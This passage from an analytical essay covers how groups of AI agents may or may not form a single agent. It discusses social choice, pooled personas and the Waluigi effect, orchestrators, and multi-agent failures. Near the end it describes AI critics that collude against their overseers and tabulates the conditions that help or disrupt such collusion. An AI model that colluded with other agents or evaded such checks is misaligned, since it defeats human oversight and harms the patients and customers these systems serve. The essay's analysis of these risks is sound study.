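| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Although each agent's answers are consistent, the majority's are not, because the group accepts the rule and both of its conditions but rejects the switch.

One repair is to vote only on the conditions and apply the rule to the results. The group then favours the switch, which two of its three members oppose. Another is to keep the vote against switching and overrule the majority on one of the conditions, for instance by recording that the deliveries will be late, although two of the three members reject that claim. The agents could instead require unanimity, but then they would often reach no decision.

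When a decision depends on three or more conditions, a group can accept something that every member rejects. In Pettit's example, three workers who own their company consider giving up a pay rise to pay for protection against electrocution. They agree that the sacrifice is worth making if the danger is serious, the protection would work and the loss of pay is bearable. Each worker doubts a different condition, so all three oppose the sacrifice, yet each condition has a majority of two to one. If the group votes on each condition and follows the results, it gives up the pay rise.

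Questions that arise months apart can produce the same conflict. Pettit imagines a political party that votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September, a majority may well favour more spending on everything else, even if every member has a consistent budget in mind. Pettit argues that a group with a purpose cannot pursue it effectively while it tolerates such contradictions, so it will usually let its past decisions constrain new ones. He calls groups that do this "integrated", as opposed to mere aggregates.

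Better voting rules do not remove the problem. List and Pettit prove that, on connected questions like these, no procedure for turning members' judgments into group judgments can satisfy all four of the following conditions.

- The procedure works for every combination of consistent views that the members might hold.
- The group's own views come out consistent and complete.
- Every member counts equally.
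- The group treats all propositions alike, and its view on each depends only on the members' views on that one.

Any three of the conditions are compatible. List and Pettit would give up the last, which allows some propositions to take priority over others. In the pharmacy case, the two conditions take priority over the switch when the agents vote only on those two.

Suppose the stock and quality agents in the table now answer no to both conditions, while the price agent still answers yes. The vote on the switch is still two to one against. But the majority now rejects both conditions, so a group that reasons from them rejects the switch, which it previously accepted. The votes on the switch therefore cannot determine the group's view of it. List and Pettit conclude more generally, in *Group agency and supervenience*, that a rational group's judgment on a proposition cannot usually be a function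 of its members' judgments on that proposition. It depends on their whole sets of views.

Critics doubt that this amounts to a group mind. *What Precedent Reveals About Group Agency* reports an empirical test of the dilemma that found no discontinuity between groups' attitudes and their members' attitudes. The paper concludes that the theory is about how to design institutions. Tuomela, in a review of *Group Agency*, objects that individuals still decide which procedure the group uses. These are reasonable objections to calling the group a new kind of being, but an inspector who asked each pharmacy agent about the switch would still predict the wrong order and have to look at the voting procedure to find out why.

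The dilemma is also about judgments more than final goals. Pettit extends it to intentions, since workers who collectively accept the pay sacrifice will also be disposed to carry it out. A group can therefore adopt a subgoal that none of its members supports. But the members usually share the purpose behind it, because in List and Pettit's account people usually form a group agent by jointly intending to pursue a shared goal. The agents in Baum's Hayek machine have no such joint intention. List and Pettit's argument therefore applies quite well to a committee of language models that have all read the hospital's instructions and keep minutes of their decisions. It gives much less reason to think that a market of simple agents has a goal.

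### Agents as probability distributions

Kulveit would like a mathematical theory in which a group and its members are objects of the same type. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2026) offer one in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*. They represent each agent as a probability distribution over outcomes, and treat the outcomes to which it assigns high probability as the ones it favours. They define an agent's utility for outcome *o* as log P<sub>*i*</sub>(*o*). This choice follows from how language models are trained, which rewards them for giving a high log-probability to the text they see.

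The agents combine by logarithmic pooling:

P(*o*) = (1/*Z*) × P<sub>1</sub>(*o*)<sup>β<sub>1</sub></sup> × P<sub>2</sub>(*o*)<sup>β<sub>2</sub></sup> × … × P<sub>*n*</sub>(*o*)<sup>β<sub>*n*</sub></sup>

The weights β<sub>*i*</sub> add up to 1, and dividing by *Z* makes the pooled probabilities add up to 1 as well. Taking logarithms turns the product into a weighted sum of the agents' utilities. Using log-probabilities as utilities fixes the scale that the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem leaves open, but someone or something still has to set the weights. The rule suits neural networks because many of them add up scores and convert the totals into probabilities. Splitting those scores into parts is mathematically the same as splitting the network into pooled agents.

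Lee and colleagues count a member as better off in the group if its average utility is higher under the pooled distribution than under its own:

E<sub>P</sub>[log P<sub>*i*</sub>] > E<sub>P<sub>*i*</sub></sub>[log P<sub>*i*</sub>]

Suppose two pharmacy agents with equal weights both strongly prefer the usual supplier. The buying agent's second choice is the new supplier, while the storage agent's is to wait a day because its shelves are nearly full.

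| | Usual supplier | New supplier | Wait a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buying agent | 0.900 | 0.080 | 0.020 |
| Storage agent | 0.900 | 0.020 | 0.080 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.918 | 0.041 | 0.041 |
| Ordinary average | 0.900 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

With equal weights, the pool multiplies the two probabilities for each outcome and takes the square root. This gives 0.90, 0.04 and 0.04, which are then divided by their sum, 0.98. Using natural logarithms, each agent's average utility rises from −0.375 under its own distribution to −0.360 under the pool. The favourite they share becomes more likely because each agent's low probability for the other's second choice reduces that choice's probability in the pool. Under the ordinary average, the favourite stays at 0.90 and each agent's utility falls to −0.417.

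Lee and colleagues prove that with only two outcomes, pooling two different agents can never benefit one without harming the other. If one agent gives the usual supplier a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.6, the pool gives it 0.79. The less confident agent gains, because its favourite has become more likely, and the more confident agent loses. If the two agents favour different outcomes, both lose. Lee and colleagues also show that with three or more outcomes, groups of any size exist in which every member gains. Ordinary averaging never produces a group in which some members gain and none loses.

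Even with three or more outcomes, some sets of agents are incompatible, meaning that at least one of them loses by pooling, no matter what positive weights they receive. And even when every agent gains from joining a group, a sub-agent inside one of them can lose.

These results establish when a group would suit its members, but not when it has a goal. Lee and colleagues also prove that one can split any distribution with no zero probabilities into any number of different pooled agents. One could therefore describe a single language model as seven agents or seven hundred, and the formula would fit equally well. The mathematics alone cannot show which of these descriptions, if any, corresponds to working parts of the model. The pooled distribution may also be only an observer's summary of what the group tends to do, with no component that represents it.

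### Luigi and Waluigi

Lee and colleagues use the same model to explain the Waluigi effect, in which training a language model to be helpful, for example, can make the opposite behaviour easier to draw out. The effect is named after the villainous double of Luigi in Nintendo's games. In their account, Luigi is a benevolent persona among the agents that pool to form the language model, and Waluigi is a persona that pushes towards the opposite behaviour.

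To measure how far two personas agree, they give each persona a profile,

*v*<sub>*i*</sub>(*o*) = log P<sub>*i*</sub>(*o*) − E<sub>P</sub>[log P<sub>*i*</sub>]

which is positive for outcomes the persona favours more than average. The overlap of two personas is the sum over outcomes of P(*o*) × *v*<sub>*i*</sub>(*o*) × *v*<sub>*j*</sub>(*o*). It is positive if they tend to favour the same outcomes and negative if they oppose each other.

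Suppose Luigi's weight rises by δ, but the model's overall behaviour may change by no more than a small amount ε. Lee and colleagues set this limit because a small enough change preserves a group in which every member gains, and because developers often penalise large changes during fine-tuning. For small changes, the effect on the model's log-probabilities is approximately the sum of each persona's change in weight times its profile. If the increase in Luigi's weight would by itself change behaviour by more than ε, other personas' weights have to change to cancel part of the effect. Either personas opposed to Luigi gain weight, or personas similar to Luigi lose some. If the similar ones keep their weight, the opposed ones have to gain.

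Suppose Luigi gives a helpful reply a probability of 0.8, Waluigi gives it 0.2, and an indifferent persona gives it 0.5. With weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4, the pooled model is helpful 63.5 per cent of the time. If Luigi's weight rises to 0.6, the model's behaviour stays exactly the same only if Waluigi's weight rises to 0.2 and the indifferent persona's weight falls to 0.2.

The example needs the indifferent persona because the weights must add up to 1, so Luigi and Waluigi can both gain weight only if another persona loses it. Lee and colleagues highlight a special case in which Waluigi is the only opposed persona and no other persona loses weight. Taken literally, those assumptions contradict the conclusion. Their more general inequality does cover cases like the example, where the weight comes from a persona with no overlap with Luigi.

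The theorem's result depends mostly on the limit on behaviour. If Luigi's extra 0.1 comes from the indifferent persona and nothing cancels it, the model becomes helpful 66.7 per cent of the time, which is presumably what the developers wanted. The theorem therefore predicts that training for helpfulness strengthens a hostile persona only when something holds the model's overall behaviour nearly constant and similar personas do not weaken instead.

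A further theorem states that, for the same small permitted change, bringing out Waluigi and then suppressing it reduces bad outcomes more than strengthening Luigi alone. Like the first result, it is an approximation for small changes. Lee and colleagues present both results as a theoretical baseline and say their personas need not correspond to anything researchers could identify inside a trained model.

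### Tests for a group agent

Pettit (2023) lists five elements of group agency: flexibility in pursuing a purpose, acquiescence by the members, authorising a voice for the group, constructing that voice, and a capacity for commitment. Several of these could be the basis for experiments on a group of AI agents.

An experimenter could test flexibility by blocking the usual route to the outcome, for instance with the nine-day supplier that the pharmacy ecology could not cope with. A committee with the goal of avoiding shortages should order earlier, go back to the old supplier, or borrow vials from another hospital. The obstacle has to be new to the group, because agents that went through many late deliveries in training may have learned a rule for them.

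To test commitment, the experimenter could let the committee settle two questions some weeks apart, then ask a third whose answer follows from the first two. A mere aggregate takes a fresh vote and may contradict itself, while an integrated group either follows its record or openly revises one of the earlier decisions. If the group keeps minutes, which the Hayek machine does not, the experimenter can also edit them. Changing the recorded delivery time from five days to nine should alter what several members do, in ways that fit together.

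Replacing a group's members helps to distinguish the group's own goal from a habit its members share. Ten copies of a base model trained to avoid shortages would avoid them even if the copies never communicated. If an experimenter switches a committee of these copies to a different base model but keeps its minutes and voting procedure, a goal that depends on the group's organisation should survive. If the committee stops avoiding shortages, the aversion probably came from the original model.

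As Drexler points out, an outsider can address the members separately. The experimenter can therefore also ask each agent what it would do and compare the answers with what the group does. In the vote on the new supplier, two of the three agents would advise against the switch that the group then makes. A gap like this suggests that the group has a goal of its own, but isn't enough to show it. The two hoarding hospitals also end up with a result that neither wants. But if the supplier's stock became unlimited, hoarding would no longer help them, so they would stop, and nothing in the pair would try to bring the old result back.

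## Whether many agents turn into one

Drexler expects a collection of AI services to be safer than a single superintelligent agent, because each service has a limited task and none directs all the others. That advantage lasts only as long as the services stay separate. If merging benefits the agents or their owners, a group without a goal of its own may acquire one as its members become more capable.

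Agents can merge in the choices they make or in how they work internally. They may keep separate memories but make joint choices that fit one utility function, as if a single agent had made them. Or they may become one decision process with a shared memory, which would make the system a unified mind. The theoretical arguments for merging are about joint choices, while the economic ones are mostly about how people build the system.

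### Money pumps and vetoes

Suppose the three pharmacy agents whose votes produced a cycle are choosing a supplier. They prefer *A* to *B*, *B* to *C*, and *C* to *A*, each by two votes to one. The hospital has a contract with *C*, and each agent would pay more than £10 for a supplier it likes better. A broker offers to replace *C* with *B* for £10, then *B* with *A*, then *A* with *C*, each for another £10. A majority accepts each offer. The hospital now has its original contract and is £30 poorer, and after 100 such rounds it has lost £3,000.

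This is a money pump. The owners of a system that loses money this way will probably repair or replace it, so capable systems should have few such cycles. John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Why Subagents?* (2019) that a system can avoid exploitation without maximising a utility function, although people often conclude that a capable system must maximise one. His example is a committee in which each member has a veto. When the broker offers *B* in place of *C*, the agent that ranks *C* first refuses, and the hospital keeps its £10. Such a committee accepts only exchanges that make every member better off, so no series of exchanges can return it to where it began.

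Wentworth and David Lorell later rejected part of this argument. Wentworth and Lorell (2023), in *Why Not Subagents?*, illustrate the problem with two people, John and David, who share a pizza and have these utilities:

| | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 0 | 0 |
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Sausage | 4 | 4 |

The two agents exchange their pizza for another only if both prefer the new one. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but one of them always vetoes an exchange between anchovy and either of the other toppings. No utility function fits the pair's behaviour. If refusing to exchange meant that two toppings had equal utility, mushroom would equal anchovy and anchovy would equal pepperoni, so the pair could not prefer pepperoni to mushroom.

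In 2019 Wentworth thought that a financial market has no single ranking of outcomes, yet nobody can pump money out of the market as a whole, because traders accept only exchanges that suit them. If he was right, a group of agents could become very competent without becoming a single agent.

### A contract that completes the ranking

The vetoes protect John and David from losses, but also make them miss gains. Suppose 20 per cent of the time they have mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, and the other 80 per cent they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni. John vetoes the anchovy and David vetoes the pepperoni, so nothing changes.

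Agreeing in advance to give up both vetoes would be bad for David with these probabilities, because he would lose his anchovy far more often than he gained it. Wentworth and Lorell instead propose that John give up his veto for certain and that David give up his with a probability of one in four.

| | Mushroom | Anchovy | Pepperoni | John's average utility | David's average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
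| Both keep their vetoes | 20% | 80% | 0% | 1.2 | 2.6 |
| Both give them up | 0% | 20% | 80% | 2.6 | 2.2 |
| David gives his up one time in four | 0% | 80% | 20% | 1.4 | 2.8 |

Under the lottery, anchovy is as likely as before, and the 20 per cent chance of mushroom has become a chance of pepperoni, which both prefer to mushroom. One utility function also fits the pair after the draw. If David has given up his veto, the pair ranks pepperoni above anchovy and anchovy above mushroom. If he has kept it, anchovy and pepperoni count as a tie, and both rank above mushroom.

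The general argument applies to any system that prefers *B* to *A* but has no preference between *C* and either of them. Such a system can fill in the missing preferences at random, in a way that keeps *C* as likely as before and moves some of *A*'s probability to *B*. It therefore has a reason to change until no such preferences are missing, at which point a utility function fits its choices. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that a group of utility maximisers has an incentive to become a single utility maximiser.

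### Bargaining, enforcement and foresight

John and David first have to agree on the probabilities. If John gives up his veto with certainty, both gain as long as David gives up his with a probability between 1/8 and 1/2. David wants that probability close to 1/8, while John wants it close to 1/2. They may argue until the offers stop coming, and Wentworth and Lorell accept that a breakdown in bargaining could leave the gaps in place.

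The two may also disagree about the facts. Suppose David expects to start with mushroom one time in ten and John expects it one time in two. David would then accept only a probability below 2/9 and John only one above 1/2, so no contract of this kind suits both. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that bets or insurance might make a deal possible, since people who disagree about the odds can both expect to gain from a bet.

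A signed contract still needs enforcement. When David has anchovy and someone offers pepperoni, he would gain by breaking his promise and using his veto. Something has to stop him, such as a court, concern for his reputation or a program that ignores his veto. An engineer who runs all the members on one computer can easily write that program, whereas companies that each run their own agent would have to trust one another or sue. The program must also contain the agreed ranking, which makes it similar to a goal store, except that the members set the goal by bargaining.

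Foresight is a weaker point in the argument. In the pizza example, the members think ahead when they sign the contract but consider only the next pizza when they trade. People who always thought ahead might accept mushroom because they expected to swap it for sausage later. The value of mushroom would then depend on how many offers remained, and the contract would have to cover changing values as well as fixed ones. Wentworth and Lorell point out that the members need no foresight if a designer, evolution or a training process sets their preferences beforehand. This may be more realistic for AI. If engineers train a group of agents on its combined score, training can remove the vetoes that lower that score, and no agent has to propose a deal.

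The obstacles seem serious, because real markets have skilled traders, lawyers and courts, yet most economists deny that a single utility function describes them. Wentworth and Lorell reply that whoever arranged the missing contracts could charge for doing so. In *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets*, the speaker who represents Wentworth claims more cautiously that many real systems avoid guaranteed losses, but far fewer take every guaranteed gain. The contract argument only works if a group can take every guaranteed gain, but a group that can only avoid guaranteed losses can still survive for a long time.

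It is also unclear whether a single agent has to fill the gaps in its preferences. Suppose a buyer cannot rank a cheap supplier against a reliable one. It swaps the cheap supplier's £1,600 offer for the reliable supplier's offer, and later swaps that for a new £1,650 offer from the cheap supplier. Neither swap went against its preferences, but together they cost it £50. The buyer could avoid this by refusing anything worse than an offer it had already given up. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson objects that once the buyer has the reliable offer, £1,650 is no worse than anything still available, so the buyer has no reason to refuse it. He may be right about what rationality requires, but an engineer can still program the rule, and a buyer that follows it will not lose the £50.

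This dispute matters in practice because Elliott Thornley has proposed using incomplete preferences to build AI systems that people can shut down. Wentworth and Lorell consider their argument bad news for this approach, unless someone finds a way around it.

### Tools that become agents

Even if agents don't want to merge, the people who use them may want a system that decides and acts by itself. In the older version of this dispute, which was about tools, Holden Karnofsky proposed in 2011 that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one but leaves the driving to a person. In his terms, a tool calculates the best action and explains it, while an agent calculates it and carries it out.

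Gwern, in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, argues that such tools will lose to agents, partly because people are slow. If a person takes a share *h* of the time needed for each decision, and the AI becomes *s* times faster at the rest, the whole process becomes faster by a factor of

1 / (*h* + (1 − *h*)/*s*)

Suppose a pharmacist's approval takes up half the time needed for each order, and an AI does the rest. Making the AI ten times faster then speeds up ordering by a factor of only 1.8, and no improvement in the AI can more than double the speed. The better the AI becomes, the more the hospital gains by removing the pharmacist. Gwern gives the example of chess played by teams of people and computers. At first people chose most of the moves, but by around 2007 human mistakes, including misclicks, increasingly decided games.

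Gwern also argues that agents will be more intelligent than tools. A system that can act may choose which data to learn from, how long to think about a question and which experiment to run next. An agent can also do whatever a tool can do, by taking no action except answering. This assumes that the agent has learned when acting does not help, which he acknowledges takes enough data. *Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool might recommend that its owner make it an agent, because the AI itself may be the owner's most capable resource, and so the best plan it can find may be one in which it acts.

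These are good reasons to expect fewer people in the loop, but weaker reasons to expect a single agent, because a hospital could replace its pharmacist with 20 autonomous buying agents as easily as with one. Gwern's argument therefore counts against safety measures that depend on human approval, but leaves open whether the agents stay separate.

### Ngo's objections to bounded services

Drexler claims that nobody will have much need for a unified general AI, because combinations of bounded services will do the same work at least as well. Richard Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, agrees that services may replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before a single general AI exists. But he sees a dilemma, because powerful services are hard to make safe individually and weak ones are hard to combine into something that can compete with a unified agent.

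Some tasks are hard to divide among services. While writing his comments on Drexler's ideas, Ngo had to keep revising his overall impression of them. He does not see how one service could hold that impression while another wrote the comments. A general AI might well have parts, but he expects parts specified by people in advance to be outcompeted by parts the system learns for itself. People may not understand what the learned parts do. Drexler's safety case, however, depends on each service having a known task.

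Many services would also need the same abilities, such as understanding language, so it may be more efficient to build them once. Ngo was largely right about this. *Updating Drexler's CAIS model*, an essay written more than four years after Drexler's report, finds that the report neglected foundation models, the large general networks that developers now adapt to many tasks. Drexler had generally pictured developers training a new model from scratch for each job. A commenter on the essay goes further and sees a trend towards one huge system that acts as a unified entity.

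The commenter's conclusion doesn't follow from shared abilities alone, since services that run on one base model can still be separate decision processes. But these services are likely to share the model's faults, and an outsider might mistake the resulting behavior for coordination.

Ngo's strongest objection concerns the service that combines the others. To handle unfamiliar tasks, this overseer would need to understand the world broadly and follow complex plans for as long as they took. If it had a goal of its own, it could use every bounded service to pursue that goal. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too, but this again depends on whether the work can be divided well enough.

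Companies might create such an overseer gradually. If an executive can no longer improve on one AI's strategic advice or another AI's execution of it, the company has little reason to keep the executive. It may then join the two systems and tell the combined system to maximise shareholder value. Drexler agrees that this is dangerous, and according to Ngo he considers it more relevant than other threats. The disagreement is more about how strong the pressure to create a central overseer will be, and whether people will resist it, than about whether one could form.

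### Orchestrators and their workers

Today's orchestrators are early versions of Ngo's overseer. In the simplest arrangement described in *How Agents Manage Other Agents* (Schmid, 2026), the main agent calls a sub-agent like any other tool and gets back a result. *Sequential subagents*, a set of teaching slides from UT Austin, recommends that each assignment specify an objective, an output, the tools the worker may use and the boundaries of the job. The slides also recommend that each worker leave the next one a durable product, such as a file, instead of a summary of its conversation.

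In the pharmacy, the orchestrator might read the managers' instruction about spending and shortages and check that the antibiotic will last seven days. It then asks a worker for suppliers that can deliver within that time. The worker must return a table of prices and delivery times, can use only a supplier catalogue, and may not place orders. A second worker can check expiry dates at the same time, because neither needs the other's answer. The orchestrator compares the results and places the order. The first worker now knows about the seven-day limit, whereas in the earlier version the worker knew only about price.

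Engineers use such teams largely because one agent's working memory is too small. Willison notes in *Subagents* that models can generally hold at most about a million tokens at a time, and often do better in tests below 200,000. A worker can read 50 supplier contracts and return one table, which leaves the orchestrator's memory free for the decision. Garg (2026) argues in *The Orchestrator's Tax* that freeing this memory matters more than speed in long projects, though he bases the argument on a single incident and calls it exploratory. But UT Austin's *Parallel subagents* estimates that work with several agents can cost about 15 times as much as a chat.

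If limited memory is the main reason for having workers, larger memories and high costs should push these systems back towards a single agent. But Schmid reports that improvements in planning and tool use have also made looser arrangements workable, in which workers persist between tasks or message one another directly. These arrangements were previously too fragile. A system whose orchestrator reads every result and makes every decision is close to a unified mind with assistants. It moves towards an ecology when the workers start deciding things among themselves, even if the orchestrator still holds the managers' instruction.

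Selection among agents can also move them towards or away from becoming a single agent. In market experiments by Qi and colleagues, selection favoured specialists in one task and combined some of their roles in another.

### A mathematical case for many agents

Liao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, make the boldest recent claim for plurality. They argue that systems of specialised agents are a foreseeable path to general AI and learn far more efficiently than one large model. If they are right, competition should preserve plural systems. Theirs is a position paper, but it supports its claim with a derivation that readers can check.

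Liao and colleagues begin with a penalty for generality. Suppose a model has one adjustable number, which should be 0 for one task and 2 for another. A single model that treats the tasks equally settles on 1 and is wrong on both. Liao and colleagues prove an approximate version of this for models with many numbers, assuming that each task has its own best setting and that every small move away from it makes the model worse. But large networks usually have many equally good settings, and they can respond differently to inputs from different tasks. Later in the paper, Liao and colleagues assume a model large enough to fit all its training data perfectly. One setting is then best for every task's training data, and the penalty disappears.

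The next step concerns the amount of data. Liao and colleagues assume that the raw inputs have many dimensions, *D*, but that each of *K* real tasks varies along only a few, *d*. With *N* training examples, and leaving out constants, they compare these errors:

Single model: *N*<sup>−1/*D*</sup>

Specialised agents: *K* × (*N*/*K*)<sup>−1/*d*</sup>

With 100 billion examples, 100 raw dimensions and ten tasks of five dimensions each, the single model's error is 0.78 and the agents' error is 0.10. The agents' advantage depends on assuming that only they can benefit from the tasks' low dimension. But the paper's own formula for how a single network improves with size uses the task's dimensions, not the raw input's. If the single model gets the same benefit here, its error is *N*<sup>−1/*d*</sup>, or about 0.006, where *N* is the number of examples and *d* is the number of dimensions per task.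 The agents then do worse, largely because their errors are added up, but even their average error, 0.01, is no better than the single model's.

Something also has to send each problem to the right agent. Liao and colleagues include the error from wrong choices, and say that the total error first falls and then rises as the number of agents grows, so some number is best. In their formula, however, the learning error is proportional to *K* and the error from wrong choices also rises with *K*, so the total is lowest with as few agents as possible. More agents would help if each then had a simpler task, which is plausible, but the formula keeps *d* fixed.

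The paper is more useful on how mistakes spread between agents. In a chain of ten agents, an error grows about sixfold if each agent enlarges it by 20 per cent, and shrinks to about a tenth of its size if each reduces it by 20 per cent. Liao and colleagues therefore recommend critics after long chains, and votes or checks before important decisions. They accept that current multi-agent systems often fail, and blame poor connections between the agents. They may be right, but this explanation makes their position hard to test unless they can say in advance which connections will work.

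Specialisation doesn't require separate agents. Liao and colleagues acknowledge that a mixture-of-experts model, a single network that sends each input to a few of its internal parts, uses the same principle. In their simplest system, one router decides which agent handles each problem, so even a complete proof would support specialised parts more than the lack of a central controller.

### Centres that designers add

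Some designers want an AI to have a central set of goals for safety. Goertzel's Webmind relied on a self-organising network to decide which of its goals mattered at any moment. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, recommend a firmer structure, in which the system has one or more stable top goals, derives subgoals from them, and lets those goals govern a significant share of what it does. They add that one of the top goals should be to understand the others better, so that the system can balance them when they conflict.

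Goertzel and Pitt argue that goals explain human behaviour only loosely. People drop goals, pursue several that conflict, and are often wrong about which one they are pursuing. Goertzel and Pitt think it would be risky to build something much more powerful than a person the same way. They accept that a system might not obey a written goal, since other processes in it could work against that goal, and their own OpenCog design leaves room for "spontaneous" activity. They also suggest embedding each top goal in a network of related concepts, so that it would keep some influence even if someone deleted it. Like Loosemore's weak constraints, this protects a good goal from damage but also makes a bad one harder to remove.

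The change in Goertzel's thinking is evidence about what designers find prudent, not about how complex minds develop on their own. How they develop probably depends on training. People may suppress a wish when others would punish it and act on it when nobody is looking, so some human inconsistency could be a useful response to social life. An AI trained for a single objective would have little reason to develop such conflicts, but one trained among competing agents, or to please audiences with incompatible demands, might develop many.

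Conflict inside a mind could make it less able to carry out a large plan. For example, if the part that allocates attention gives nearly all of it to one obsessive sub-agent, the others may notice the mistake but be unable to correct it. But developers will build many AI systems and will tend to keep the ones that work. Internal conflict is therefore a poor safeguard in the long run, even if it makes most early systems less dangerous.

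### One hospital or twenty

Suppose one hospital runs 20 buying agents on its own computers. It can overrule any agent's veto, retrain all the agents on a single score and make them share their records. The agents may need the same facts for nearly every order, and the hospital loses money whenever two agents work against each other. The hospital would then have good reason to give one component the final decision, though it might still keep separate agents because memory is limited.

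Now suppose 20 hospitals each run one agent. Each hospital has private records, different expectations about deliveries and its own patients to protect. No program can overrule all the agents, and most orders do not require them to cooperate. The agents could remain separate even if they became far more capable, because greater intelligence would not give any hospital a reason to hand over its antibiotics.

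During a drug shortage, the 20 agents might sign a contract to share the limited supply and appoint a coordinator to stop hoarding. If the contract covered only that drug and the hospitals could leave it, the agents would share one goal but remain separate in everything else. If the coordinator also controlled the hospitals' budgets and gained more authority with each renewal, the hospitals could end up with a single buyer that none of them had intended to create.

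## Where alignment can be located

Even if each of the 20 hospitals has an agent that serves it faithfully, the agents could together empty a regional supply that everyone needs. To prevent this, people can train and instruct each agent, set the rules and incentives that connect the agents, or specify and test what the whole system brings about. These three levels largely coincide in a unified mind, because a single agent produces all the behaviour, but in an ecology, success at one level may not fix the problem at another.

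### Five permitted draws

Suppose a hospital keeps an emergency reserve of 400 vials. Each of its five wards has an agent that may draw up to 25 per cent of the reserve, or 100 vials. An infection spreads through the building, and all five agents request their full allowance, 500 vials in total. Four wards get 100 vials each and the fifth gets none, although no agent has exceeded its limit or misread its instructions.

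If each of *n* agents may draw a share *c* of the reserve, their limits protect it only when *n* × *c* is no more than 1. Here it is 5 × 0.25 = 1.25. An engineer who tested the agents one at a time would not see the problem, because every test would have *n* = 1.

The hospital could fix this inside the agents by instructing each one to consider the other wards, but that works only if an agent can find out what the others need. It could instead change the rules. If each of the five agents is limited to 20 per cent of the stock, they can never overdraw, but if a single ward has an outbreak and needs 150 vials, it gets only 80 while 320 sit unused. A shared ledger that refuses any draw larger than the remaining stock is more flexible. The ledger has to check the stock and record the draw in one step, or two agents that both read "100 left" at the same moment will both take 100. It also serves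 whoever asks first, so the managers still have to decide whether the sickest patients should take priority.

The managers want a result that holds across the whole system, such as "no ward goes without vials while another has some to spare". They can test for this result in a simulation or use it to score the agents in training, but they can only build it into an agent or a rule.

| | What people specify | What they train or set | What they test |
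|---|---|---|---|
| **Inside each agent** | A good decision for one ward, including its duties to the others | The base model and its instructions | One agent on many cases |
| **In the connecting rules** | Limits, priorities, payments, and who may stop whom | The ledger and the permissions | Several agents, including some that try to cheat |
| **In the whole** | The result for all patients | A joint score, which acts through the agents and rules | The full system under unfamiliar loads |

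Some writers place most of their hope or doubt in one row. In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) argues that nobody can fully align a general agent from the inside. Autonomy, creativity, lifelong learning and other qualities that make it useful also let it deceive and disobey, and later experience may dilute its original training. He thinks the most we can expect is behaviour that is "almost always acceptable" to almost everyone it affects. His evidence comes mainly from people and animals, and may be a poor guide to systems that developers can copy, test and retrain. Even if each agent almost always behaves acceptably, a larger group is more likely to include one that doesn't. If each of 20 agents behaves acceptably on 99 per cent of days, and their failures are independent, all 20 do so on only 82 per cent of days.

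Ruan (2026), in *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract*, instead looks for the remedy in the rules, and says explicitly that it is not better alignment of individual models. Ruan would have one part of the system set the terms of a task, another carry it out, and a third check the result before releasing it. This is an unreviewed working paper from a foundation that promotes its own digital token, and its main case study is a design for cross-border payments. The separation of powers is a sensible precaution, but it would not have saved the fifth ward. An agent that only set limits could still have chosen 25 per cent, and a checker that compared each draw with its limit would have approved all five.

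### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) sorts group failures by the agents' objectives and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same objective fail to achieve it together. In conflict, agents with different but overlapping objectives reach an inefficient outcome, like the two hospitals that both hoarded. In collusion, agents cooperate when people do not want them to, as when competing firms agree to keep prices high.

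The reserve could have run out because of miscoordination or conflict. If all five agents want as few patients as possible to go without, none has a reason to lie, so one can announce its draw and the others can adjust. If each cares only about its own ward, announcing an upcoming draw of 100 vials gives the others a reason to hurry. The draws look the same in both cases, so someone who watches only the group as a whole can't tell whether better communication will help. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less common as AI systems get better at communicating, but they don't expect this of conflict and collusion, which more capable agents could make worse.

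In a small driving experiment demonstrating miscoordination, researchers trained one copy of GPT-3.5 on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. A vision model described each road scene to both. The pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, whereas two copies without this training failed in 2 of 40. Because the experimenters built in the clash, the failure rate doesn't measure how often such clashes occur on their own. But the experiment shows that training can make each agent better by its own local standard while making the group much worse.

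In one example of conflict, Piatti and colleagues had groups of language models share a lake, a pasture or a limit on industrial pollution. The best of the 15 models kept the resource from collapsing in only 54 per cent of cases. In related work, one agent's overuse often led the others to take more, which sped up the collapse.

Collusion between pricing programs may already have cost drivers money. German petrol stations began to adopt adaptive pricing software widely in 2017. According to a study that Hammond and colleagues summarise, adoption raised margins by 28 per cent where two stations competed, and by 9 per cent across all markets with some competition. Such software may learn to keep prices high without being programmed to collude, because high prices are profitable when rival programs learn the same. A station's owner might call the software perfectly aligned, but the station's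 customers would not, and aligning each program more closely with its owner would not help them.

### Checks among untrusted agents

If aligned parts can make a misaligned whole, unreliable parts might also make a reliable one. Suppose a buying agent proposes 10,000 orders, of which 1,000 would harm patients. Three critics examine each order. Each critic misses 20 per cent of harmful orders and wrongly objects to 5 per cent of good ones, and their mistakes are independent. If any critic can stop an order, only 8 of the 1,000 harmful orders get through (1,000 × 0.2³), even though none of the four agents is trustworthy alone. But the critics also block about 1,280 of the 9,000 good orders. If at least two critics must object to stop an order, they block only about 65 good orders but let 104 harmful ones through. The agents are the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the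 rule for stopping an order.

AI critics might also let a harmful order through on purpose. People have often dismissed checks among very capable systems because they expected the systems to conspire against their overseers. Drexler replies that collusion is fragile, even among superintelligent question-answering systems, and that engineers can choose conditions that disrupt it.

| Conditions that help collusion | Conditions that disrupt it |
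|---|---|
| Few agents | Many agents |
| A partial conspiracy is enough | One defector ruins the conspiracy |
| Similar agents, with shared histories and objectives | Different agents, some with opposed objectives |
| Repeated decisions that everyone can observe | Single decisions, mostly unobserved |
| Every agent knows that these conditions hold | Agents know little about their strategic situation |

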